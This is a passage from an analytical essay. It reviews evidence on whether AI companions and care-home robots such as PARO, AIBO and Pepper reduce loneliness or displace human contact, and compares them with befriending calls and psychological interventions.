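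Sharkey and Sharkey think families may withdraw too. They imagine relatives telling each other, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". A son who can look in on his mother through a remote-controlled robot may be less likely to visit her in person. They also distrust studies that compare a robot with nothing. They point out that a prisoner in solitary confinement might benefit from a robot companion but would benefit far more from friendly company. To learn whether a robot is a good use of money, researchers would have to compare it with something like a regular visitor who holds the person's hand and chats.

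No trial could settle the moral part of this reply, which includes the claim that a society owes its lonely members human company. It also includes Sparrow and Sparrow's view that giving someone a machine in place of a friend is disrespectful. They argue that people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are, so a robot that makes someone happy by deceiving them still harms them. In a later paper, Robert Sparrow acknowledges that human carers can be disrespectful too, but says that people widely recognise this as a moral failing.

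The argument about deception assumes that companions comfort people only if they mistake what the companion is. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt this, because they think older people may enjoy acting as if a robot understood them while knowing that it does not. The survey that Sahandi and Banks analysed supports them to some extent. Even the most attached group rated their AI's capacity for feelings at 3.94 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint. But the participants were 38 years old on average, and someone with dementia may be much easier to mislead.

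Researchers can measure whether companions reduce the contact that families and institutions provide. They could provide companions in some care homes and not in others, then compare visitor books, relatives' phone calls and staff hours per resident over a year or more. If these held steady, the care ethicists' prediction would be wrong, though their objection about respect would remain. Sparrow and Sparrow inferred the prediction from the economics of care, without counts from homes that had introduced robots. They proposed a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of older people would question experts on both sides at length and then choose among realistic options. They expected participants to reject most uses of robots in care. Such a poll would record what older people want but would not measure whether robots reduce visits.

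One of their reasons for doubting robot companions is now out of date. In 2006 they wrote that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. The people in Sahandi and Banks's survey had had their AI companions for an average of 19 months. Companions that hold people's interest for longer are more useful to isolated people, but they also make it easier for a family to believe that an elderly relative is fine.

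The reply about policy is of little use to a man who will be alone this winter whatever the government decides next year. Bloom's argument holds for him. This does not mean that his council should treat the AI companion as a reason to fund fewer visits, the decision that most concerns Sparrow and Sparrow.

### The facts in dispute

Bloom told Nautilus that the dangers of chatbots are an empirical question. He compared them to self-driving cars, which he said people should judge by whether they kill less often than human drivers, not by whether they ever kill anyone. People who expect AI companionship to displace human contact disagree with those who don't on four questions of fact.

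The case for comfort depends partly on how long the relief lasts. Both sides accept that a chatbot can make someone feel better in the short term. In Harvard-led experiments, users felt relief on each day of a week's use, but it did not build up. If the relief wears off within months, as the residents' interest in ifbot did, then comfort is a weak argument for most users, though a person with nobody may still be glad of a few easier months. Lasting relief would strengthen the argument, but it would also make Bloom's worry about losing the signal of loneliness more serious, because users would have less motive to seek company for as long as the relief lasted.

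An average change in time spent with people could hide both gains and losses. If the students' reports to Maples and colleagues were accurate and the gains and losses were of similar size, the average would show a small increase, even though about one user in twelve spent less time with people. Researchers therefore need to report how many users lost time with people as well as the average change.

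Isolated people may also respond differently from everyone else. Kraut's second internet study found that people with little support did worse the more they went online, which conflicts with the argument from need that isolated people have the most to gain and the least to lose. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found a similar pattern. Those who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be less lonely at the next survey, but they also tended to become more anxious about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Students who started with more support from people got more of the benefit and less of the anxiety. Few college students have nobody at all, however, so the result may not apply to a housebound man of 85.

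Finally, the result may depend on how the companion behaves. De Freitas would keep the constant availability and warmth but remove the displays of distress when a user tries to leave. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest a companion that tracks how much human contact its owner has had and alerts carers when the amount falls very low. If such choices make a large difference, a trial of one companion will be weak evidence about others, and redesigning an app that displaces human contact could make it add to that contact for the same users.

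## What reduces loneliness without AI?

Sharkey and Sharkey wanted researchers to compare a companion robot with a regular visitor instead of with nothing. Charities, nurses and psychologists have tried to reduce loneliness for decades, so there are hundreds of studies to use for such a comparison. If a chatbot lowers loneliness by a fifth of a standard deviation and a student's phone calls lower it by half a standard deviation, the chatbot is better than no company but much less effective than the calls. The studies also give some idea of which parts of human help matter and whether a machine could supply them.

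### Four kinds of help

Programmes to reduce loneliness differ in what their organisers think causes it. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) sorts them into four strategies.

Some programmes try to reduce loneliness by giving people more opportunities to meet, on the assumption that they would get on if they did. In one American programme, organisers offered blood pressure checks in the lobbies of cheap single-room hotels, where older residents kept to their rooms because of disability and fear of crime. People came down for the checks, talked, and over time found common interests.

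Befriending organisations provide company directly by matching an isolated person with a volunteer who visits or phones regularly and has no professional role. Reviewers usually count this as social support, and it is the kind of help an AI companion most resembles. Befriending is common and cheap, but Laermans, Scheers and colleagues noted in *Friendly visiting by a volunteer for reducing loneliness or social isolation* (2023) that it was unclear whether visits in person reduce loneliness, isolation or both.

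Social skills training is based on the assumption that participants want company but handle it awkwardly. They practise holding a conversation, talking on the phone, giving and accepting compliments, and coping with silences.

Some therapy targets lonely people's expectation of rejection, to try to break the cycle of guardedness that Cacioppo and Hawkley described. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a therapist teaches them to notice a thought such as "she didn't wave because she can't stand me" and treat it as a hypothesis they can test. According to *A life less lonely*, the therapy is expected to change people's thoughts first, then how they behave toward others, and finally their loneliness. In behavioural activation, one component of CBT, the person picks something they value, such as seeing more of a sister, plans the steps and works out how to deal with obstacles.

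### How large the effects are

Masi and colleagues pooled 50 studies of programmes to reduce loneliness, published up to 2009. Loneliness fell by 0.37 standard deviations in the 12 studies that measured a single group before and after a programme, by 0.46 in the 18 that compared groups without random assignment, and by only 0.20 in the 20 randomised trials. People tend to join a programme when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway. Masi and colleagues add that loneliness may itself push people to reconnect without help, as Cacioppo thought. A survey of companion users when they install an app and again a month later couldn't separate the app's effect from this recovery.

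In the randomised trials, the most effective strategy seemed to be addressing people's thoughts about others, which reduced loneliness by an average of 0.60, against 0.16 for social support. More opportunities to meet (0.06) and social skills training (no reduction) had no detectable effect, though each of those averages came from two trials.

Researchers have cited the result for therapy ever since, but it came from just four trials with about 350 people in total, the smallest of which had 22. In one of the four, residents of a Taiwanese nursing home took part in reminiscence sessions. The researchers who later ran the Texan telephone trial described these sessions as sharing experiences, not as structured work on mistaken thoughts. The Taiwanese trial may therefore be evidence for the benefits of being listened to as much as for those of therapy.

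The largest review so far is *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (Lasgaard and colleagues, *American Psychologist*, 2025), which pooled 280 studies. Across 122 randomised trials, loneliness fell by 0.50 standard deviations in the short term, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 31st percentile. Psychological programmes again did best, with a moderate effect, while skills training, social networks and social support had small to moderate effects. Effects one to six months after a programme ended were about as large as those in the first four weeks.

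The gap that Masi and colleagues found between uncontrolled and randomised studies has reversed slightly in the newer review, where single-group studies averaged 0.38. This may not mean that programmes have improved, because many recent trials compare treatment with a waiting list, which makes almost any attention look effective. Lasgaard and colleagues rate their confidence in their own estimates as low or very low. In another review, *Interventions for loneliness in older adults*, only 8% of the original studies were of the highest quality.

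The averages in smaller reviews are unstable. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* pooled 16 trials and found an average reduction of 0.65 standard deviations, but one trial reported an improvement of 8.8, which is not believable for any treatment of loneliness. The few studies in that review with later measurements showed no clear lasting benefit. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* found a more plausible average of 0.46 for CBT across seven trials, although individual results ranged from almost zero to one standard deviation.

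*Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 randomised trials of digital programmes and provides the most useful figures for judging AI companions. Loneliness fell by 0.19 standard deviations among people who did psychological exercises alone on a screen, and by 0.34 among people who did them in groups. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the advantage of groups is likely but not certain.

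| Review | Kind of help | Trials | Fall in loneliness, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masi and colleagues | All kinds, randomised only | 20 | 0.20 |
| Masi and colleagues | Social support, including befriending | 12 | 0.16 |
| Masi and colleagues | Changing thoughts about others | 4 | 0.60 |
| Lasgaard and colleagues | All kinds, randomised only | 122 | 0.50 |
| *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions* | CBT | 7 | 0.46 |
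| Hansen and colleagues | Psychological exercises alone on a screen | 13 | 0.19 |
| Hansen and colleagues | Psychological programmes online in a group | 6 | 0.34 |

The WHO Commission on Social Connection took a similar view of the evidence in 2025. Christopher Mikton, a technical officer at WHO, told Down To Earth (*Loneliness global health crisis, 1 in 6 affected in last decade*) that most of the evidence concerns psychological treatments such as CBT, and that it is "pretty good". The Commission also recommends parks, community groups and other meeting places, but says these need more research. The summary slides for WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* list "non-human companionship" as a strategy for individuals, alongside social support and skills training, but give no effect sizes.

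### The telephone trial

*Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness* (Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of phone calls from laypeople in the summer of 2020. The 240 participants were clients of Meals on Wheels Central Texas, a charity that delivers food to people at home. Their average age was 69, four in five were women, more than half lived alone, and all had at least one chronic illness. The researchers randomly assigned half to four weeks of calls and the other half to no calls.

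The 16 callers were aged 17 to 23, and nearly all were undergraduates. They had an hour of training by video, mostly in asking questions about whatever the other person brought up, and up to another hour on logistics. They received no training in therapy. The researchers told them their goal was to learn from the people they rang. Each caller had six to nine participants and rang each one on five days of the first week, at a time the participant had chosen. After that, participants could choose to have two to five calls a week, and 58% kept all five. The calls were meant to last under ten minutes, though some ran over.

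Average scores on the three-item UCLA Loneliness Scale fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among people who received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 in the other group. The final difference of 1.1 points, or 0.48 standard deviations, is about one step on one question per person. Depression and anxiety also fell. But a call every weekday, like a nightly chat with a chatbot, could by itself change someone's answer to the question about companionship. Participants also completed the De Jong Gierveld scale, which asks more about how people think about their relationships than how they feel. The difference there was only 0.17 and could have been due to chance.

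The programme needed few callers. The schedule included about 2,000 calls, which at ten minutes each would have taken about 340 hours, or roughly five hours a week for each caller. Each caller received $200, or about $27 per participant. These figures leave out the staff who recruited the callers and held weekly feedback sessions, and the charity's workers, who followed up 34 reports of problems such as worries about safety, food or money.

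Kahlon and colleagues did not measure loneliness again after the calls stopped. *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation* (Kwok, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial in Hong Kong, which suggests that relief from friendly calls may not last. The trial recruited 1,151 lonely people aged 65 and over who lived alone, in poverty and without internet at home. Volunteers aged 50 to 70 offered each person eight half-hour calls over four weeks. Some participants had ordinary friendly conversations, and the others learned either behavioural activation or mindfulness, exercises in noticing and accepting what one feels.

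Loneliness fell in all three groups by the end of the calls, and it continued to fall afterwards in the mindfulness and behavioural activation groups. Two months later, the mindfulness group was 2.2 points below its starting score on the 20-item UCLA scale, and the behavioural activation group was 1.5 points below. The friendly-call group was 0.7 points below its starting score, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

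Even the largest of these changes is small on a scale from 20 to 80, and half the participants had dropped out by then. Kwok and colleagues report a 1.96-point advantage for behavioural activation over friendly calls, but 1.1 points of that gap existed before the calls began. The trial is therefore modest evidence that people keep more of the benefit when they learn something from the calls.

### Being heard or being cared for

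The calls in Texas could have helped because someone listened, which a machine might imitate, or because someone cared enough to call. Kahlon and colleagues could not separate the effect of the callers' empathy from the effect of receiving calls. They cite earlier work in which a weekly check-in call made no difference, so receiving calls is probably not enough, although most of their participants chose to be called much more often than once a week.

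Several details suggest that being heard was enough. The callers were strangers, and everyone knew that the programme would end after four weeks. *Empathy as a predictive signal* proposes that sympathy comforts people because it promises future help, but participants had little reason to expect any from these callers. Which of the 16 callers a participant had also made almost no difference to loneliness. Current AI could do much of what the callers did, such as ringing at a convenient time, asking about what the person had just said, and keeping notes of what to ask next time. It could also do this for far more people, and for longer than four weeks.

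But participants also knew that a young person had chosen to spend time on them. The similar results across callers fit this explanation, because all 16 had volunteered and, as Kahlon and colleagues point out, probably wanted to help. Participants could also be useful to the callers, whose instructions to learn from them encouraged this. An 80-year-old woman, for example, could tell a student how she got through her first year of widowhood.

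Hansen and colleagues suspect that social support often does little for loneliness because it goes one way, whereas real connection involves giving as well as receiving. The people who make the calls may benefit too. *Evaluating a Phone-Based Support Program to Address Loneliness* (Perissinotto, Kotwal and colleagues, 2022) reports that 77% of the programme's staff and volunteers said they felt more connected themselves. Kwok and colleagues deliberately recruited lonely volunteers. Replacing such callers with a chatbot could therefore deprive both the caller and the recipient of some company, even if the recipient feels no worse.

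Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering one group calls from a student and another group the same schedule of calls from an AI, and telling everyone which they were getting. If loneliness fell equally in both groups, being heard would be enough to reduce it. A trial that paired students to text each other comes closer to this comparison than the telephone studies do. Until someone runs the comparison with isolated older people, the Texan result slightly favors being heard as the explanation, at least for relief over a few weeks, because the callers offered little beyond conversation.

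### Whether people gain contact

Kahlon and colleagues also gave participants the Lubben scale and expected their scores not to change. The average score fell from 12.6 to 11.9 among people who received calls and from 13.1 to 13.0 among those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students added company for a month and left participants' circles of friends and relatives roughly as they were, so the calls were a supplement by the definitions used for AI companions.

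The people in the Hong Kong trial were more isolated. Their Lubben scores averaged about 8, and a score below 12 usually indicates isolation. Two months after the calls, scores had risen by 1.3 points among those taught mindfulness, 0.7 among those taught behavioural activation and 0.2 among those who had friendly calls. But the three groups finished at about the same level and many people dropped out, so this is only weak evidence that the structured calls led to more contact.

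Other trials give more reason to think that a programme can act as scaffolding. *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* reports that, in a trial with housebound older adults, behavioural activation increased social connection and reduced loneliness more than weekly social video calls did. In 2019, Lindsay and colleagues tested the smartphone mindfulness course on which Kwok and colleagues based theirs, and found that stressed adults who took it had more social contact as well as less loneliness. This matters for AI companions because people followed the course on a phone.

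Most researchers have not measured whether interventions reduce social isolation. Hansen and colleagues reviewed 40 trials, and only 8 measured it. *Systematic Review of Efficacy of Interventions for Social Isolation of Older Adults* found some improvement in 19 of 24 studies, but the studies' definitions of isolation varied so much that a person who felt better supported could count as less isolated without having met anyone. *Effectiveness of interventions to address different types of vulnerabilities* found that exercise programmes had a small benefit for social functioning, and that the evidence for everything else was mostly limited or conflicting.

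Different kinds of help may also address different problems. In an earlier review of reviews, Hansen and colleagues found that arranging contact and support had weak and inconsistent effects on loneliness but showed some promise against isolation, while psychological programmes were the most promising for loneliness. For example, a weekly lunch club can give a man company without changing his belief that the others only put up with him. Therapy might change that belief but leave him with no more company than before.

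### Who takes part

People who are both isolated and lonely are hard to find because few organisations know of them and many of them are ashamed to ask for help. Kwok and colleagues found most of their participants by going door to door in 102 public housing estates. Of the 4,152 people they screened, 1,917 were eligible, and 60% of those agreed to take part. Kahlon and colleagues started with 510 names from a charity that already delivered meals to these people, reached 296 by phone and enrolled 240. The charity's list would not have included people unknown to any service. Both trials also excluded people with cognitive impairment.

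Men are particularly scarce in this research. They made up about a quarter of the participants in Hong Kong and a fifth in Texas, and women were a clear majority in 35 of the 40 digital trials. The pooled effects are therefore weak evidence of what would help an isolated man who would never agree to a visitor.

An AI companion might suit him better, because he can start using one without telling anyone that he is lonely. Hansen and colleagues say digital programmes could reach people whom other programmes miss because of shame, poor health or distance. But the participants in Hong Kong had no internet at home, so a companion would have had to reach them over an ordinary phone line. People who have an app also may not act on its suggestions. Nod, an app for American students, set its users "social challenges", but they completed very few, and *Social connection interventions and depression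 in young adults* reports no overall effect on their social connection.

### What a companion could supply

The right comparison for an AI companion depends on who is choosing. A housebound woman whom nobody has offered to phone should compare it with whatever else she would do that evening. A council should compare it with the best human programme it could buy for the same money, and phone calls from students, at $27 per person, are a demanding standard. A developer who wants to know whether conversation adds anything should compare it with self-guided exercises on a screen, which reduce loneliness by about 0.2 standard deviations.

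| Ingredient | Evidence from human programmes | What a companion could do | What needs another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, attentive conversation | Less loneliness after four weeks of calls; little left two months after friendly calls in Hong Kong | Most of it, at any hour and with no end date | Knowing that someone chose to call |
| Changing the expectation of rejection | Among the larger effects, though from small trials | Help the user notice the thought and plan a test | The test |
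| Planning activities | Lasting but small relief; some sign of more contact | Set goals, send reminders, work round obstacles | Someone to do them with |
| Practising social skills | No effect in two early trials, small to moderate in newer reviews | Rehearse a conversation many times | Reactions the user cannot predict or restart |
| Being useful to someone | Plausible, but trials have not isolated it | Very little | Someone who benefits |
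| Belonging to a group | Larger effects for online groups than for exercises done alone | Nothing directly, unless it introduces users to each other | The group |

A companion could therefore imitate most of befriending, but befriending is one of the weaker kinds of help. A companion is most likely to do more by delivering CBT and behavioural activation, much of which consists of questions, plans and reminders. Self-guided programmes already offer these, and Hansen and colleagues saw signs that they work better when a professional is involved, although the difference was not statistically significant. A companion might supply some of what the professional adds, such as detecting that a user has avoided the same phone call for three weeks.

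A chatbot cannot supply the evidence that changes the user's mind about other people. Suppose a woman believes that her neighbours avoid her because she is dull. A chatbot can ask why she thinks so and suggest inviting one of them for tea. If it responds enthusiastically to everything she says, she may feel less dull for an hour, but she learns nothing about the neighbours. Only a neighbour can show her that she was wrong, and the neighbour might turn down the invitation.

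## Do robots in care homes bring people together?

*Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that up to 42% of care home residents are lonely, compared with 10% of older people living in the community, even though residents eat in the same room and see staff several times a day. A robot might get a lonely resident talking to other residents, or it might replace their company.

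The evidence is easier to judge if we separate three outcomes that researchers often group together as social benefits: how much residents interact with the robot, how much they interact with other people, and how lonely they feel.

### Something to talk about

Researchers have tested PARO, a robot modelled on a baby harp seal, in care homes far more than any other robot. Takanori Shibata developed it at a Japanese national research institute, drawing on therapy with live animals. It is 57 centimetres long and weighs about 2.5 kilograms, according to Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*. According to Yu, Hui and colleagues (2015), in *Use of a Therapeutic, Socially Assistive Pet Robot (PARO) in Improving Mood*, it has sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and posture, and can tell which direction a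 voice comes from. When stroked or spoken to, PARO moves its head and flippers, blinks and makes seal-like noises. It can learn to respond to a name, but it cannot crawl or talk.

PARO cannot talk, so it can only start a conversation by giving people something to talk about. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 19 studies of robot pets in care homes, mostly of PARO, and found many accounts of this happening. Staff joked with residents about the robot and described it as an icebreaker. A therapist watched a woman who could no longer speak touch her husband's hand while they both stroked PARO. Relatives said the robot gave them a change from the usual topics, and one said "it certainly makes the visit easier".

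In 2006, Turkle, Cory Kidd and Will Taggart reported that PARO encouraged social interaction in nursing homes, especially when carers or researchers joined in.

In the same year, Giusti and Marti described what happened in an Italian nursing home when a therapist put PARO on a table and left five residents alone with it for 20 minutes. One woman was telling the seal how she would walk it when it grew up, but she could not remember the word "leash", so another woman supplied it. The residents were talking to each other without staff leading them. But the researchers did not film similar sessions without PARO, so they could not tell whether something else on the table would have worked as well.

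A robot can also draw conversation away from people. Chang and Šabanović took PARO to an American nursing home 35 times over 13 weeks and let residents, staff and visitors use it as they liked. One resident asked the seal whether someone had gone off and left it there, then told it, "My son left me here". Without the robot, the resident might have told a neighbour or a nurse, or might not have told anyone.

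Residents can also quarrel over a robot. Abbott and colleagues found accounts of people becoming so attached to a robot that it harmed their relationships with other residents. Inoue and colleagues asked staff to step in if anyone monopolised the robot seal.

### The robot or the gathering?

In a typical PARO session, a member of staff gathers a few residents round a table, passes the robotic seal from lap to lap and asks whether anyone used to keep a dog. Researchers compare these residents with others who received only usual care. If the PARO group talks more or feels better, the robot may be the reason, but so may having a reason to sit together and a person asking them questions.

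In a Norwegian trial, Jøranson and colleagues (2015) arranged half-hour, staff-led group sessions with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks. About three months after the sessions ended, scores for agitation and depression had improved relative to those of residents who received usual care. This is encouraging, but similar group sessions without a robot, such as looking through old photographs with staff, might have had the same effect.

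The comparison group determines which explanations researchers can rule out.

| What the other residents get | What both groups have in common | What could explain a better result with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Ordinary life in the home | The robot, the gathering, the person leading it, or novelty |
| Another activity with the same leader and group size | The gathering and the leader's attention | The robot, or a dull alternative |
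| A soft toy or a switched-off PARO | Something to hold, and the person who brings it | The robot's movements and sounds |
| A living dog with the same visitor | The visitor, and something to stroke | Something the robot offers that the dog does not |
| The same visitor with nothing | The visitor | Having anything at all to stroke or talk about |

Yu and colleagues planned a trial to separate the effect of the robot from the effect of meeting in a group. They would assign 40 people with dementia at a Hong Kong day hospital to weekly half-hour groups of three or four, with either PARO, a robotic seal, or games such as Jenga and Chinese checkers. The same facilitator would run both kinds of group. Researchers would review videos of the sessions minute by minute, counting separately how often each person interacted with the seal or game, with other participants and with the facilitator. They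 would also record how long staff spent prompting people. The paper reports no results, but few completed trials have been designed as carefully.

In a small Australian trial in 2013, Wendy Moyle of Griffith University and colleagues gave 18 residents with dementia five weeks of group sessions with PARO, a robotic seal, and five weeks of reading groups. Some residents started with PARO and others with reading. Staff led both groups for 45 minutes three times a week. Residents showed more pleasure and had better quality of life with PARO. Gathering in a group cannot alone explain the difference, because the reading groups met just as often, but reading may have been less fun. The researchers did not measure loneliness.

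The main trials also differ in which outcomes they can tell us about:

| Trial | Residents and sessions | Comparison | Interaction with the robot | Interaction with other people | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARO, New Zealand, 2013 | 40 residents; mostly groups, 12 weeks | Outings, crafts, films or bingo | More than with a resident dog | More residents joined in conversation during sessions | Fell |
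| PARO, Australia, 2017 | 415 residents with dementia; individual, 10 weeks | Switched-off PARO, or usual care | More than with the switched-off PARO | Not a main outcome | No measure |
| AIBO, United States, 2008 | 38 residents; individual, 8 weeks | Living dog, or no visits | Attachment similar to that with the dog | No measure | Fell, as with the dog |
| Pepper, England and Japan, 2021 | 33 residents; individual, 2 weeks | Usual care | No comparison | No clear difference in social functioning | No clear difference |
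| PARO, Japan, 2026 | 85 residents with dementia; shared table, 1 month | The same sessions less often | No measure | No measure | No measure |

### Interaction with the robot

Residents pay attention to PARO, a robotic seal. The best evidence comes from a large Australian trial that Moyle and colleagues ran in 28 care homes and published in 2017. The trial randomly assigned whole homes to PARO, to a PARO without batteries or to usual care. Three afternoons a week, a research assistant handed the resident the seal, followed a script and left them alone with it for 15 minutes. Abbott and colleagues report that residents talked to and touched the working seal more than the one without batteries.

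This comparison removed both the group and the facilitator, so the seal's movements and sounds must have held residents' attention. But it also left few opportunities for the seal to prompt conversation between people. Moyle and colleagues focused on engagement, mood and agitation. Their trial is by far the largest of PARO, but it hardly tests whether PARO brings people together.

In Denmark, Karen Thodberg and colleagues compared visits in which a person brought a dog, PARO or a soft toy cat to nursing home residents. Each of the 100 residents had a ten-minute visit twice a week for six weeks. Residents touched, looked at and spoke to the dog and PARO more than the toy cat, and Aarhus University, where Thodberg works, reports that the dog kept their attention better than PARO or the toy cat. More severely impaired residents tended to turn to the animal, whether real or artificial, while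 more able residents tended to turn to the visitor.

The Danish result could be good or bad for human contact, depending on the resident. Someone who can no longer follow a conversation may be able to enjoy a visit only because there is a robot seal to stroke. But a more able resident who gets one visit a week might do better without the seal.

Some residents never take to a robot. Abbott and colleagues found that a few residents in the large Australian trial would not do much with PARO unless asked, and that one reacted strongly against it. In other studies, people lost interest as the robot became part of their routine, though some warmed to it over time.

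### Conversation with other people

The most direct evidence that PARO gets residents talking to each other comes from the New Zealand trial by Robinson and colleagues (2013), which ran PARO sessions twice a week for 12 weeks. More residents took part in conversation during these sessions than during sessions with a resident dog or during the home's normal activities.

However, staff encouraged PARO groups to pass the seal round and had topics ready in case conversation dried up. The comparison activities included films and bingo, which leave less room for talking. The extra talk could therefore have come from the format of the sessions rather than the robot. Residents also talked more in PARO sessions than in sessions with a living dog, which suggests that the seal itself helped, but researchers would need to run dog sessions with the same prompts to be sure.

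A stuffed toy may be enough to increase residents' contact with staff. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* (Figliano, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of PARO with a stuffed lion. Residents talked more to PARO, but interaction with staff increased in both groups. Figliano and colleagues rated the study as having a high risk of bias. Even so, one would expect this result if human contact depends more on a staff member bringing an interesting object than on what the object can do.

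Other results are mixed. Loveys, Prina and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*, cite a New Zealand trial with 30 people with dementia and their carers. Participants who used PARO communicated more with staff. Two studies without a comparison group also found better communication or social skills after PARO sessions. Loveys and colleagues judged most of the studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, often because data were missing.

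In all these studies, researchers or staff had to arrange sessions. In *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022) instead gave each of four homes in Cornwall a robot cat and a robot dog, and let staff decide how to use them. Four other homes carried on as usual for four months. Scores on a communication scale did not differ clearly between the groups, though the scale measures how well residents can converse, not how often they do.

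Staff notes give a better idea of who was talking to whom. In calendar entries that staff wrote during the trial, Bradwell and colleagues counted 25 mentions of residents communicating with the pet, but only two of residents communicating with other people or speaking better. In interviews at the end, staff mentioned communication with people or better speech 19 times. The interview count may be higher because staff remembered a few striking conversations, such as those with residents who had barely spoken before, or because they hadn't thought ordinary chat worth writing down.

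Staff also tended to give the robots to particular residents, whom the researchers call "adoptees". Some residents kept a robot day and night, and a robot that stays in one person's bedroom no longer gives people in the lounge something to talk about. Staff in these homes made entries on 109 days, and gave a group session as a reason for use only ten times, compared with 40 for entertainment and 33 for anxiety. The pandemic began during the trial and made sharing risky, so homes might use robots more sociably in normal times.

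Even where PARO clearly gets people talking, it may do so only while it is on the table. Abbott and colleagues list conversation during sessions among the outcomes for their trials, but not contact at other times. Two women who laugh about the seal on Tuesday might start sitting together at lunch, which would be scaffolding in the full sense, or they might not speak again until the seal returns.

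### Loneliness

Loneliness fell in the New Zealand trial relative to the comparison group, but the evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* reports 17 residents in each group and describes the decrease as slight. Depression and quality of life did not differ between the groups.

In the American trial, Banks and colleagues (2008) compared the robot dog AIBO with a living dog called Sparky. Residents of three homes spent half an hour a week alone with one of the dogs, or had no visits. Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008) reports that after seven weeks, both visited groups were less lonely than residents without visits, and did not differ statistically from each other. AIBO had this effect even though, as Abbott and colleagues note, it stayed in its cradle.

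The trial does not establish that a robot dog is as good as a real one, because the two groups may have ended up about equally lonely if the person who brought the dog or the robot did the residents good. Abbott and colleagues could not establish whether staff led the sessions, and no group in the trial received a visitor who brought neither. With 38 residents divided among three groups, the trial could also have missed quite a large difference between Sparky and AIBO.

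When Abbott and colleagues combined the New Zealand and American results, loneliness was on average 0.51 standard deviations lower with a robot. The uncertainty range was a fall of 1.24 to a rise of 0.22. The average is about as large as the effect of the students' phone calls in Texas, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

Some evidence suggests that when robots relieve loneliness, they do so without bringing residents together. Banks and Banks (2005) found that visits from living dogs reduced loneliness more when residents had the dog to themselves than when they shared it in a group, and concluded that socialising was not the main cause. AIBO, a robot dog, also seemed to work in individual sessions. *The Impact of a PARO Intervention on Depression and Well-Being* (Chen, Moyle and Jones, 2019) reports that loneliness also fell among 20 depressed care home residents in Taiwan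 who each kept a PARO, a robot seal, day and night for eight weeks. That study had no comparison group. Researchers or dog handlers may have provided some of the company in all three studies, but the residents did not need to talk to one another to feel better.

Most of the evidence about conversation comes from groups, while much of the evidence about loneliness comes from people who had the robot or the dog to themselves. Researchers have not shown that PARO makes residents less lonely by starting conversations. A home that wants residents to talk to each other should put the seal on a table in the lounge. Giving it to one lonely resident may relieve her loneliness without adding to her human contact.

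A robot that talks might do more. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, in eight English care homes and one Japanese care home. Residents in two groups had six private sessions with Pepper, of up to three hours, over two weeks, while a third group received only usual care. Pepper could chat, play music and games, show videos and help residents call or message their families. For one group, it started with knowledge of the resident's culture, so it might raise football with an English resident. For the other, it made more generic guesses.

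On a loneliness scale from 8 to 32, the average fell from 16.8 to 15.8 among residents with either robot and rose from 15.7 to 16.5 among those without one. That gap is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a worthwhile benefit, but with 33 people it could easily be due to chance. Social functioning did not clearly differ either. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report how many calls residents made to their families, which would have been the simplest test of whether Pepper increased their contact with other people.

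Results were more positive for emotional wellbeing, which was better among residents with a robot than among those without. However, most of the difference came from the usual-care group, whose average dropped from 83 to 68 out of 100 in two weeks. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these residents may have wanted a robot and been upset to see others get one. Of the 99 residents whom researchers considered eligible, 45 agreed to take part, and the most common reason for refusing was being too tired.

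Pepper's conversation in 2019 was also far more limited than a current chatbot's. Newer evidence on talking robots in dementia care is sparse. The 2026 review *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* includes an eight-person pilot of Pepper that ended early because of the pandemic, and a pilot in which 19 people talked to a robot called Ludwig. They generally liked Ludwig, but their conversations with it were shorter and had more misunderstandings than conversations with people.

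Bradwell and colleagues describe a hospital trial that roughly makes the comparison Sharkey and Sharkey wanted, between a robot and a regular human visitor. Wexler and colleagues gave 80 older patients a robot cat or dog to keep during their stay, while 80 others received 15-minute visits from a nursing student. The patients with robots were less lonely and had less delirium and fewer falls. But they had the robots day and night, so the result suggests that constant company from a toy can do more for loneliness than brief company from a stranger. It doesn't show how a robot in a care home would compare with someone who visits for an hour every week and becomes a friend.

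### Whether staff spend more or less time with residents

Critics such as Sparrow and Sparrow fear that homes will use robots as an excuse to provide less human care. Supporters hope that robots will save work and leave staff more time for residents. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* (2023) reviews research on the claim that assistive devices can make care more efficient and improve wellbeing at once, which it calls the double-benefit argument. There is little direct evidence on how staff use their time after a robot arrives.

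One reason is that researchers usually tell staff what to do. When a trial requires a carer to lead PARO groups, residents get more of that carer's time by design. Papadopoulos and colleagues told care staff to do their jobs as usual and not to rely on Pepper. That was sensible for the residents' sake, but the researchers therefore could not find out whether staff would otherwise have spent less time with residents.

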